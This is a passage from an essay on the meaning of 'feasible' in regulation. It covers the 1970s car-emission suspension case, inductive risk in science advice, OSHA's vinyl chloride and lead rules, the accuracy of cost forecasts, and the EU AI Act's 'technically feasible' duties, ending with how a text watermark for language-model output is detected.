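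The manufacturers challenged the refusal in court, arguing that technology was "available" only if it already existed when they applied. The D.C. Circuit rejected this because the manufacturers' own engineers admitted that they could keep making improvements during the two years before production. The agency was allowed to make predictions, but it had to show that its method was reliable.

Judge Leventhal, writing for the majority, then compared the harm that each of the two possible mistakes would do. If the agency wrongly granted the suspension, Americans would breathe dirtier air than necessary. The Academy expected one year's delay to have only a small effect, because the 1974 rules already required cars to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. Leventhal added that strict limits might even increase pollution for a while, because the new cars would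 cost more and drive worse, so people might keep their old ones longer.

If the agency wrongly refused the suspension, manufacturers might be unable to sell their 1975 cars, and about one in seven American jobs depended on car production. Leventhal thought the government would never let the industry shut down and would instead relax the limits at the last minute. That would hurt whichever company had done most to comply. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors, would already have equipped its factories to make cleaner cars with worse performance, and would then have to compete with rivals that no longer needed to make them.

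George Allen, an EPA official who had sat on the hearing panel, had come to the opposite conclusion. He said that if the agency refused the suspension and nobody could comply, it could recognise the mistake and relax the limits. If it granted the suspension and the technology turned out to exist, it would be too late, because many people would have relied on the decision. "You can correct the one; you probably can't correct the other," he said. In the formula's terms, Allen judged E to be large compared with I, so he thought the companies should need strong evidence of infeasibility. Leventhal judged I to be the larger of the two.

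He used this comparison to decide how much proof to require. Courts distinguish the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be, from the burden of proof, which determines who must provide it. The formula roughly explains the usual standards. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should be at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure of guilt before convicting. If the two errors are equally bad, as judges generally assume in civil cases, anything above 50% is enough, a standard lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence.

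Leventhal thought the agency had come close to requiring the carmakers to prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, and he held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. Since he believed that wrongly refusing the suspension was the worse mistake, the formula would have supported a threshold below 50%. He did not go that far, but he got a similar result by dividing the burden of proof. The companies had to produce their test results, because they controlled them. The agency then had to show that its predictions were reliable enough to outweigh those results, because it had designed the prediction method. It had not estimated its margin of error, although the Academy had put the uncertainty in the manufacturers' data alone at 20% to 30%.

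The court sent the case back to the agency for a new decision within 60 days, without ruling that the limits were infeasible or ordering a suspension. It suggested that interim limits might be a compromise.

Congress had listed the public interest and the available technology as separate conditions, but Leventhal found that officials could not in practice assess the technology first and the stakes afterwards. His reason, which is very close to Rudner's argument, was that deciding how much proof to require about the technology "inescapably involves many of the same considerations" as deciding what is in the public interest.

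Chief Judge Bazelon agreed that the agency should reconsider, but he objected to the majority's reasoning. He said he didn't know enough about deterioration factors to judge whether the agency's statistics were valid, and he would have required the agency to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided. He also wanted the public interest to be an independent ground for a suspension, whereas the majority had dealt with it "indirectly, through the device of burden of proof". Under his approach, the agency could have found that the companies could probably comply and still given them another year in case it was wrong, which would have kept the technical estimate separate from the judgement about stakes.

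### Converters and Honda's engine

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973 and set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones for California.

| Limit or proposal (grams per mile) | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 limits | 3.4 | 39 |
| Ford's proposal for 1975 | 1.6 | 19 |
| Interim limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Academy's proposal, without replacing the converter | 1.1 | 8.2 |
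| Interim limits for 1975 in California | 0.9 | 9 |
| Academy's proposal, replacing the converter once | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| Original limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Even the manufacturers' side accepted that large reductions were possible. The dispute over whether "the limits" were feasible was only about the last part of the reduction. An official who could answer only yes or no would have had to ignore the middle of the table.

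Most new American cars had catalytic converters in 1975, including nearly all of General Motors' models, so the agency had been right about which technology would work. No one knows whether large American cars could have met the original limits that year, because after the suspension no manufacturer had to try. A mistaken claim of infeasibility can persist, as Southwood warned, whereas an impossible rule soon leads to obvious failures.

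Honda, which hadn't applied for a suspension, met the limits without a converter. Its CVCC engine had a small extra chamber above each cylinder. A fuel-rich mixture burned there first and ignited a much leaner mixture in the cylinder, so the fuel burned more completely. The EPA tested cars with this engine in December 1972, two months before the court's decision, and they met the 1975 limits. American carmakers doubted the design would work in large cars. Honda then rebuilt a Chevrolet Impala's engine with the same design, and that car also met the limits in a test.

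Honda's success shows that at least one manufacturer could meet the limits with at least one car. It is weaker evidence against the claim the American companies needed to prove, that they could not equip their factories for a full range of cars within two years. The companies had also contributed to their difficulty. The D.C. Circuit noted that they had invested billions in the conventional engine and concentrated on devices to clean its exhaust.

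Leventhal's estimate of E now looks too low. He assumed a delay of one year and insisted that his decision did not support a longer one. But Congress and the EPA postponed the original limits again, for various reasons, and the hydrocarbon limit first applied to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models. The delay cannot all be attributed to this case, but anyone estimating the harm of excusing a developer "for a year" should allow for the chance that the delay will last five or six.

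### Judgements made during the research

The EPA could not have followed Jeffrey's advice just by replacing "they can comply" with a probability, because it had already made contestable choices in making its predictions. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that inductive risk arises at every such stage, including when scientists choose a method, describe their data and interpret the results. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which growths were tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless exposure but less likely to permit a dangerous one.

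The EPA official who left out some of the Chrysler's readings was in the same position. If the malfunctions had nothing to do with the converter, including those readings would have made the technology look worse than it was. But drivers' cars also malfunction, so leaving them out may have made it look better than it was. Any probability calculated afterwards would have depended on that choice without showing it.

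Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies that scientists don't have to make such choices. They can report how the result changes with each reasonable choice, or weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tells its authors to match their statements to what they know. An author with good enough evidence gives a full probability distribution. With less evidence, she might give only a range or an order of magnitude, and if scientists hardly understand a process, she says so.

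On this approach, an official in 1972 could have reported that the Chrysler would emit between 0.18 and 0.68 grams of hydrocarbons at 50,000 miles, depending on how quickly its converter wore out, and that the limit was 0.41. An engineer who cannot prove that no scanner will work may still be certain that the six she tested failed. This claim is weaker than "it is infeasible", but it helps a regulator decide whether to pay for more research.

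Douglas doesn't think hedging removes the problem. In a later book, which Betz quotes, she points out that scientists must also decide whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and she regards the decision to ignore a remaining doubt as a moral one. Betz answers that a sufficiently cautious statement is as certain as "plutonium is toxic", which policymakers accept without worrying about inductive risk. He seems right that such statements exist, but the range of 0.18 to 0.68 isn't one of them, because the true deterioration factor might have been 3. To be as certain as Betz wants, the official would have had to widen the range or admit that it might not contain the true figure, and either would have made the report less helpful.

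Betz also separates two conclusions that people draw from inductive risk. The first is that scientists can't avoid value judgements. He doubts this even where the evidence leaves a choice open, since a scientist could choose by rolling a die, and it is unclear which values that would express. The second, which he attributes to Douglas, is that scientists should not avoid value judgements, because ignoring the consequences of a mistake is irresponsible. An engineer who always demands 95% confidence out of habit may not be judging the stakes. But someone injured because a safeguard was missing could reasonably complain that the engineer should have done so.

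### Turning beliefs into reports

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele considers the step from what scientists believe to what they tell policymakers. She agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's own version of the argument, but thinks scientists who advise governments must make value judgements for practical reasons. They have to communicate in some particular form, and even if their beliefs are private, what they say is a public decision with public consequences.

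On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" means one between 33% and 66%. Suppose an engineer has to use this scale and can say only that the chance the scanners will fail is somewhere between 60% and 75%. Neither phrase fits that range. The regulator may drop the rule if she chooses "likely" and keep it if she chooses "about as likely as not". She has to choose one, and it would be strange if she gave no thought to which mistake would hurt more people. Researchers face the same problem when they must rate the feasibility of a policy as "high", "medium" or "low".

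She could avoid this particular choice by writing "between 60% and 75%" if the regulator lets her. So whoever designs the form partly determines how often experts have to make value judgements. Steele's point is strongest where officials demand a single word, such as "infeasible".

### How much of the separation view survives

If nobody has told an expert how sure she must be before calling a requirement infeasible, she has to choose a standard of proof herself. To that extent Rudner is right, and her verdict depends on values even if the word "infeasible" has a purely factual meaning. Defenders of the separation view can accept this, since they never wanted experts to deliver verdicts.

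They can also ask the regulator to decide beforehand how sure they must be. If the regulator tells an engineer to say "infeasible" only when she is 90% sure, she can follow that instruction without agreeing with it. The regulator then makes the judgement about E and I. But the regulator can't settle every small choice this way. The EPA had to make assumptions about lead in petrol, replacement converters, wear, unusual readings, the laboratory equipment and the difference between prototypes and production cars. Two plausible values for each would give 64 predictions. Ruckelshaus had 60 days to decide and could not have ruled on every combination. His staff had to pick the ones that mattered, which would have meant judging which errors were worth worrying about.

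These choices affect the conclusion only when the evidence leaves enough doubt. If the engineer were 99.99% sure that the scanners could not meet the limit, she should say so unless wrongly excusing the owner was more than 9,999 times as bad as imposing an impossible rule. Requiring 50% confidence instead of 95% would reduce the 3.4 million years of testing in Butler and Finelli's example to about 800,000, which is still impractical whatever one's values. The 1975 limits were a much closer question, because a different deterioration factor could reverse the answer.

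On close questions, careful experts may report that they cannot tell, and the result then depends on who has the burden of proof. Ruckelshaus read the 1970 Act as keeping the limits in force unless the companies dispelled the doubt. The court read it as making the companies' test results sufficient unless the agency could show that its predictions were reliable. Experts can leave that choice to lawmakers, as the separation view recommends, but lawmakers might not make it. The Senate bill specified a preponderance of the evidence, but Congress removed those words from the final Act without replacing them. The agency and the court then had to decide how firmly a carmaker must have "established" that it could not comply.

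## Whether deadlines and demands change what is feasible

Even if a carmaker proves it cannot meet a limit by 1975, it might still be able to meet it by 1980. The deadline is the least stable part of an infeasibility claim, because what anyone can finish by a given date depends on how hard they try, which depends partly on what other people demand.

A forecast that a deadline can't be met can come true because a regulator acts on it. Suppose a better scanner for the warehouse carts would take 24 engineer-years to develop, and the work divides evenly among the engineers. Two engineers would take 12 years and eight would take three. A regulator proposes to require the new scanner in four years. The manufacturer, which has two engineers on the project, says nobody can meet the deadline. If the regulator believes this and drops the rule, the manufacturer has no reason to assign more people, and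 the scanner arrives in 12 years. If she imposes the rule anyway, the manufacturer assigns six more engineers and finishes a year early.

Real projects are less flexible. If the scanner also needs a five-year endurance trial, hiring more engineers cannot get it ready in four. How much a demand can speed up a project therefore depends on which steps take up the time.

### Rules that demand more than anyone has achieved

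A technology-forcing rule requires performance that industry has not yet achieved, so that industry develops the means. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers only "to the extent feasible", so American courts had to decide whether it could write such rules. In *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that OSHA could require firms to improve existing technology or develop new technology.

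*United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall*, the 1980 decision about lead, set the usual test of feasibility. As *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* quotes it, a technology counts if industry already uses it, or if someone has conceived it and it is "reasonably capable of experimental refinement and distribution within the standard's deadlines". But OSHA sets the deadline, so a limit may pass the test if OSHA allows five years to comply instead of two.

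OSHA used this freedom in the lead rule, which cut the limit from 200 to 50 µg/m³. According to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, OSHA accepted that secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old batteries, could not meet the new limit immediately. It gave them five years to rebuild their plants or adopt new processes.

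While the case was pending, the court let OSHA enforce the limit but suspended the duty to install engineering controls (OSHA 1981). The court then upheld OSHA's feasibility findings for secondary smelters and nine other industries. Six of the remaining industries were still disputing OSHA's new findings when the D.C. Circuit (1991) took up the matter again over a decade later.

### The vinyl chloride rule

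OSHA's 1974 rule on vinyl chloride is the standard example of a successful technology-forcing rule. Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make polyvinyl chloride (PVC), the plastic in many pipes and floors. In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich reported that three men who had worked at its PVC plant in Louisville had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, an extremely rare cancer. By the time the rule reached the Second Circuit, the record documented 13 deaths.

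In April, OSHA replaced the existing limit of 500 parts per million (ppm) with an emergency limit of 50 ppm. Within days, an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. In May, OSHA proposed to reduce exposure to the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect, about 1 ppm.

Industry had already said that it could not meet much weaker limits. The Cry Wolf Project, a campaign that collects failed industry predictions, quotes a working group of the Manufacturing Chemists' Association from March 1974. The group called any limit below 50 ppm "all but impossible to meet" and said it would mean liquidating a major industry. Yet Dow reported that it had kept average exposures below 50 ppm since 1960, with one exception. Dow's record does not establish what PVC plants could do, because firms made the gas in highly automated open-air plants and PVC indoors. But Goodrich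 testified that average exposures in several of its PVC plants were only 35 to 40 ppm early in 1974 and had fallen to 12 or 13 ppm by that summer's hearing.

OSHA's consultant, Foster D. Snell, was more careful than the association but also doubted that 1 ppm was achievable. After visiting plants, it concluded that engineering could bring average exposure down to between 2 and 5 ppm where firms made the gas, and to between 10 and 15 ppm where they made PVC. Below these levels Snell saw "significant engineering uncertainty or infeasibility", which covers both not knowing how to do something and being unable to do it. The price of the gas would rise by about 4% at 2 to 5 ppm, and by about 72% if exposure had to be undetectable. The manufacturers relied on Snell's report when they told the court that engineering would never achieve 1 ppm.

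OSHA replied that no plant had yet installed every available control, so any estimate of the lowest achievable level "must necessarily involve subjective judgment". It agreed that plants could not reach 1 ppm in every job in the near future, but believed they would "in time" reach it for most jobs most of the time. Neither "never" nor "in time" includes a date, so nobody could have tested the two forecasts without adding a date.

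The final rule set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours. Where engineering controls could not achieve that, employers had to get as close as practicable and supply respirators. The Second Circuit called the rule "entirely feasible" because respirators could make up any shortfall. In later rules, OSHA did not count respirators when it worked out the lowest feasible limit. The court also thought the manufacturers needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities", noting that the industry had called the emergency limit of 50 ppm impossible and then improved enormously within weeks.

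The Office of Technology Assessment found that the industries that made the gas and PVC complied fully within 18 months. They mostly used methods already under discussion, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and redesigning reactors. A new "stripping" process, which nobody had foreseen, came on the market within a year. It improved the production of PVC resin and reduced exposure. Snell had predicted a total cost of about $1 billion, but the industries spent between $228 million and $278 million. An industry forecast of up to 2.2 million lost jobs was for a shutdown of every PVC plant, and nobody had shown that the rule would cause one.

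The outcome refutes the claim that the industry could not survive a limit below 50 ppm. It is slightly weaker evidence about what engineering alone could achieve, since a plant could comply by giving respirators to the workers in its most difficult jobs. It also doesn't show that the manufacturers were lying, because they may have known little about controls they had never had a reason to try.

### Predicted and actual costs

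The Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's predictions with the results for eight rules. The table shows the five rules that limited exposure to harmful substances, with costs for the industries the office examined.

| Rule and industry | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Did firms meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Yes, within 18 months |
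| Cotton dust, 1978, textiles | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Yes |
| Lead, 1978, secondary smelters | $150 million of investment | At most about $20 million | No, most were still above the old limit in 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984, hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Yes, nearly all within 18 months |
| Formaldehyde, 1987, foundries | $11.4 million a year | About $6 million a year | Yes |

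Actual costs were lower than predicted for a different reason in each industry. Foundries met the formaldehyde limit by buying resins with less formaldehyde, although OSHA had assumed they would install ventilation. Textile mills replaced old machinery partly because of demand for cleaner air but also because of foreign competition, and the new machines were faster and produced less dust. Smelters saved money mainly by not installing the controls, so the lead rule's gap between predicted and actual costs, the largest in the table, is not evidence that the rule succeeded.

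Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, examined 28 rules, most of them American. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of 3. For the other 11, the estimates were about right or the evidence was unclear. But for rules by OSHA and the EPA, estimates of unit costs, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and were too low about as often as too high. Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits to pollute.

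Total and unit costs can err in opposite directions because

total cost = number of units × cost per unit.

Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend £200,000 each, or £20 million in all. The equipment turns out to cost £240,000, but half the plants ignore the rule, so the industry spends £12 million. The regulator has overestimated the total cost and underestimated the unit cost. In a working paper with the same title, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) give OSHA's 1976 rule on coke ovens as a case in which spending was far below the forecast mainly because many firms did not comply. They also list a rule whose total cost OSHA underestimated. That rule, on powered platforms used to maintain tall buildings, was another of the eight rules that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed.

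Later reviews mostly agree that forecasts of total cost tend to be too high. The Smart Prosperity Institute (2018), a Canadian research body, also found that forecasts tend to overestimate what firms spend to comply with environmental rules. But frequent overestimates don't prove that forecasters are biased. Suppose that nine rules cost £80 million each and one goes badly and costs £280 million, so that the average is £100 million. A forecaster who cannot tell which rule will go badly, and so predicts £100 million for each, will overestimate the cost of nine rules but get the total exactly right.

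### When the technology did not arrive

The lead limit for secondary smelters is the clearest failure among OSHA's rules, because it had passed the legal test. OSHA had pointed to two new technologies. One was a smelting process from the firm Bergsoe, but the only American secondary smelter to use it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The other, which recovered lead with chemical solutions instead of a furnace, was still not ready in 1994. Workers had less lead in their blood by then, partly because of respirators and better hygiene, but lead in the air at most plants still exceeded 200 µg/m³, four times the new limit.

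This doesn't establish that 50 was infeasible. The price of lead collapsed after 1979, OSHA enforced the engineering requirement weakly, and few smelters invested as much as the rule assumed. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that capable analysts still disagree about what the case teaches. Meeting a limit shows that it can be met, but failing after little effort is much weaker evidence that it can't.

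A rule can also fail when the technology works. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use presses that start automatically when a sensor detects that the worker is clear. European factories already used them, and OSHA expected American firms to save $182 million a year, far more than the presses would cost. But the rule required an independent body to certify each system, and no insurer or other organisation volunteered to do it, apparently because they feared lawsuits. By 1995 no American factory had installed such a press.

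California's quota for zero-emission cars failed on its original timetable. In 1990 the state's Air Resources Board required that such cars, which in practice meant battery-electric cars, make up 2% of the largest manufacturers' sales in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In 1995 experts appointed by the board reported that suitable batteries would not be in mass production by 1998, and the next year the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002. It later let manufacturers meet much of the 2003 quota with very clean petrol cars and hybrids. Manufacturers could build electric cars, and General Motors built about 1,100 in the late 1990s, but they lacked a battery that would give enough range at a price most buyers would accept. It was probably true that they could not meet the quota by 1998, but not that they never could, since by 2023 about a fifth of new cars sold in California ran on batteries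 alone.

Congress made a larger misjudgment about cellulosic biofuel, which producers make from fibrous plant material such as maize stalks. A 2007 law required fuel companies to use 500 million gallons in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022, but it also required the EPA to lower the figure for any year in which the agency expected production to fall short. For 2012 the EPA lowered it to 8.65 million gallons, and producers registered only about 20,000. For 2022 it required 630 million, about 4% of the original figure, and most of that was gas from landfills and similar sources. The law put the duty on refiners and importers, but other companies had to develop the fuel, so a refiner could not comply by trying harder, whereas a PVC manufacturer could fix its leaks.

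### The limits nobody tried

Researchers can compare a forecast with its result only if regulators adopted the rule, and regulators seldom adopt rules they think industry cannot meet. For example, *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* reports that industry and unions had already agreed on 1 ppm when OSHA adopted that limit for butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber. The rule's success is therefore little evidence of what a demand can achieve. Unions had earlier asked for 0.2 ppm, and nobody found out whether plants could reach it.

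OSHA also considered making grain elevators clean up explosive dust once it was 1/64 of an inch deep, but decided that this was neither technologically nor economically feasible and chose 1/8 of an inch. The Office of Technology Assessment could not check that verdict, because experience with the weaker rule does not show whether firms could have met the stricter one. It could check OSHA's refusal to set a limit below 1 ppm for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment. OSHA had refused because instruments could not measure lower levels reliably. That was true in 1984, but better instruments appeared soon afterwards, partly because people were worried about the gas.

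An invented example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose an industry calls 100 proposed limits infeasible, but 64 of them are achievable. The regulator adopts the 60 that look most promising, 54 of which are achievable, and drops the other 40, 10 of which are achievable. The industry was wrong about 64% of the limits, but researchers who study only the adopted rules will find it wrong 90% of the time. They will also miss the 10 achievable limits that the regulator dropped.

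Researchers also select which rules to study. Harrington and colleagues needed rules whose actual costs somebody had carefully measured, and such measurements are uncommon. Eight of the 25 rules in their working paper used economic incentives, although such rules are a tiny fraction of the total. Harrington and colleagues suggest that this is because data on these rules are easier to get and economists take a special interest in them.

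### How far to trust the forecasts

The cost studies provide less evidence about companies' forecasts than people often suppose. Harrington and colleagues tested only regulators' estimates because companies have a motive to exaggerate. They also describe a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared forecasts by the EPA and by industry with actual spending on pollution control. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. That study used totals for whole sectors, so it is only a rough guide.

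The direction of the error seems to depend on what the forecaster wants. Officials who want to build a railway or a stadium often underestimate its cost, and firms that want to avoid a rule tend to overestimate theirs. Firms can also be wrong because they have not yet looked for a cheaper way to comply. When American officials considered a strict limit on the fungicide hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three animals.

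A forecast may have been right for the date it concerned and still look wrong later. In 1986 no factory could make the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially. By the early 1990s most new American cars used it in their air conditioning, in place of a chemical that damages the ozone layer. Harrington and colleagues point out that if industry protests delay a rule and firms use the time to find better methods, the rule will cost less than forecast, even though an immediate rule might have cost about as much as the firms had said.

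These cases suggest some rules of thumb but are too few to prove them. A company's claim that it cannot comply deserves little weight if another firm is already close to the limit, or if the company has not tried controls that others use. Both were true of vinyl chloride. The claim deserves more weight if compliance depends on a process that nobody has run at full scale, as it did for smelters and cellulosic biofuel. Regulators' forecasts deserve similar caution. Regulators often overestimate total cost, but they also expected new technology in lead smelting and car batteries that did not arrive on time.

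### Causing a fact and being part of it

OSHA thought workers' lives important enough to demand 1 ppm, the manufacturers responded, and plants that could not have met the limit in 1974 could meet it in 1976. Someone might conclude that feasibility is not value-independent after all. But this confuses two claims:

- Values cause the facts to change later. What people care about affects what they demand, and their demands lead others to develop new methods.
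- Values are part of the present claim. Whether an industry can meet a limit by a given date depends, even now, on what is good or acceptable.

The vinyl chloride case supports the claim about causes, which a defender of the factual view can accept. A town that values trade may strengthen a bridge to carry forty-tonne lorries. The town's values explain why the bridge is strong, but an engineer can measure its strength without sharing them. Value-independence fails only if values are part of what the engineer reports.

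A forecast is harder to make than a measurement, because the forecaster has to allow for what people will demand. An engineer in 1974 could have written

P(success) = P(rule) × P(success | rule) + P(no rule) × P(success | no rule).

Suppose she thought there was a 50% chance that OSHA would issue the rule, an 80% chance that plants would reach 1 ppm by 1976 if it did, and a 10% chance that they would if it didn't. Her overall forecast would be 45%. An investor might want that figure, but it wouldn't help OSHA decide whether to issue the rule. For that, OSHA needed the 80% and the 10%. She could estimate both without deciding whether the rule was a good idea.

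In this calculation, the demand changes what the plants will probably do. Whether it also changes what they *can* do depends on the obstacle. A manufacturer with eight engineers could have assigned them all to the scanner before anyone required it, so the rule affects only its effort. But a warehouse owner may be unable to buy a scanner because no supplier will develop one for a single customer, or to raise her prices because her rivals keep theirs low. A rule that binds every warehouse can remove both obstacles. So she may be right that she cannot comply alone, even if the whole industry could comply together.

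The present claim can depend on values through the level of effort the speaker assumes. "Not by 1976 with our present staff" is a factual claim, but "not by 1976 with reasonable effort" is partly evaluative, because someone has to judge how much effort is reasonable to expect. OSHA was making a different point when it remarked that estimates of the lowest achievable level involve "subjective judgment". It meant that the evidence was thin, and two engineers with the same values can still make different guesses from thin evidence.

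A federal appeals court relied on a similar distinction in 2013, when oil companies challenged the EPA's forecast for cellulosic biofuel production. The EPA had leaned towards a high forecast because Congress wanted the industry to grow. The court held that the agency had to aim for accuracy instead. A high forecast might attract investors and so lead to more production. An official's hopes would then have helped cause the extra production, but they would not have been evidence for the forecast when she made it.

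## Digital laws that require safety "as far as technically feasible"

The US Congress gave carmakers a numerical target and a deadline, so the requirement was clear even while people disputed whether carmakers could meet it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 often sets no figure, and instead requires companies to make some AI systems as safe, or their output as easy to recognise, as is "technically feasible". How much the Act requires therefore depends on what that phrase covers.

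### Reducing risks by design

Article 9 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 9(5), they must then eliminate or reduce those risks "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development", and control any they cannot eliminate. Someone must also judge the residual risk "acceptable". Article 9(5) doesn't specify who, but in practice the developer judges first.

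The European Commission's original 2021 proposal said "as far as possible" instead. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, objected that this wording left no room to consider costs and was too indeterminate to work. A developer can nearly always run another test or train another model, so one who had to do everything possible might never finish. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and required more openness about how people judge a risk acceptable. They also wanted regulators to give guidance and affected people to have a say, as one would expect if judging a risk acceptable is a value judgement.

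The final text replaced "possible" with "technically feasible". Taken literally, the new phrase is hardly more lenient than the old one, because a design can be technically feasible and still ruinously expensive. The law's leniency comes mostly from the neighbouring paragraphs. Article 9(3) limits the whole duty to risks that developers can "reasonably" reduce through design or technical information, and Article 9(4) provides for "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures.

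Suppose some screening software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants from one ethnic group and 4% of everyone else. One redesign would reduce the 8% to 6% for £50,000, and another would reduce it to 5% for £2 million. Both redesigns are technically feasible, so on a literal reading of Article 9(5) the developer must pay for the better one. A developer who reads the paragraph alongside the surrounding ones may argue that the last percentage point isn't a risk it can reasonably remove. An engineer can supply the figures, but they don't settle whether removing that risk is reasonable.

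### What the Commission means by "technically feasible"

Article 50(2) uses almost the same phrase in requiring developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial.

| | Article 9(5) | Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Eliminate or reduce risks by design | Mark AI-generated content and make it detectable |
| Standard | Residual risk is acceptable | Marking is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable |
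| Limit | "in as far as technically feasible" | "as far as this is technically feasible" |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Developers may take it into account |
| State of the art | Not mentioned | Developers may take it into account |

Article 50(2) leaves it unclear whether cost helps determine what is technically feasible or is a separate reason for doing less. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) chose the second reading, calling technical feasibility "an objective notion" that does not depend on a particular developer's resources. A small company therefore cannot call a watermark technically infeasible just because it cannot afford one.

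The guidelines have a separate test for cost, which is whether it is out of proportion to the benefit. A car's navigation system may use a weaker mark if nothing it generates can leave the car, because its output is unlikely to deceive anyone. Some engineering designs that never leave a company need no mark. Only one of the guidelines' special cases depends on feasibility. In that case, developers may leave out the mark for content that a virtual reality system generates and discards in real time, if marking it isn't technically feasible and users know that the content is artificial.

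The Commission keeps the technical question apart from the judgment about cost, as the separation view recommends. But its definition of "technically feasible" includes choices about what to hold fixed. A solution counts as feasible only if the developer can implement it with current technology "within the specific technical architecture" of the system. A developer who built a system in a way that makes marking difficult may therefore have a better excuse than one who planned for marking. Developers also don't have to use a method that isn't yet on the market, so the rule is not technology-forcing as the vinyl chloride limit was. The guidelines define the state of the art partly by what people accept as "good practice", although developers must keep up as practice improves.

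### How the code of practice fills in the phrase

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out the details. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission considers the code adequate and lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

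Bontcheva and colleagues found that usually no single technique meets all four requirements, so the code generally calls for two. One is signed metadata, a tamper-evident record attached to the file. The other is a watermark, a pattern in the content that people don't notice but software can detect. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and "very short text" needs neither. In *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the law firm Freshfields interprets "very short text" as text under 200 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time.

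The experts' first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), explained that very short texts are hard to mark because marking would reduce their quality. Marking them is "infeasible" in the weakest sense, since the developer could add the mark but would lose something people want. The experts also asked for advice on how to mark software code. The Commission's guidelines later excluded code from the rule on the ground that computers rather than people are meant to interpret it, so nobody had to decide whether marking it was feasible.

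The code requires the marks to survive ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing and printing followed by scanning. Developers must also test them against attempts to remove or forge them. But the code specifies only "low error rates", without a maximum, and until recognised benchmarks exist, developers may use their own. Two companies with the same watermark could therefore set different targets and reach different conclusions about whether it is reliable enough.

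For high-risk systems, technical standards are supposed to do what the code does for marking, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, names this delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* and Lumenova AI (2026) set out the several dates that the amendments changed.

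| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Marking, for systems that came on the market on or after 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking, for older systems | 2 December 2026 |
| Making different companies' watermark detectors work together (code signatories only) | 2 February 2027 |
| Article 9, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9, for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

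The same amendments ban systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, but lawmakers did not use the word "feasible" in this ban. If such images are a foreseeable result of a system made for other purposes, its developer must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To be adequate, the safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Like the British duty to do what is reasonably practicable, this wording makes it obvious that someone has to judge how much protection is enough.

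### What a watermark survives

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. It then nudges the model towards green ones. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, picks green tokens only as often as chance would suggest. If half of the vocabulary is green and a passage of T tokens contains g green ones, the detector calculates

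z = (g − T/2) ÷ (√T/2).

A human-written passage reaches a z of 4 only about 3 times in 100,000. To reach it, a passage of 200 tokens must contain at least 129 green ones, or 65%. A passage of 25 tokens must contain 23, or 92%, which would often force the model to choose odd words. The method also works badly when there is only one right answer, as in a quotation or a sum, because the model then cannot favor green tokens.

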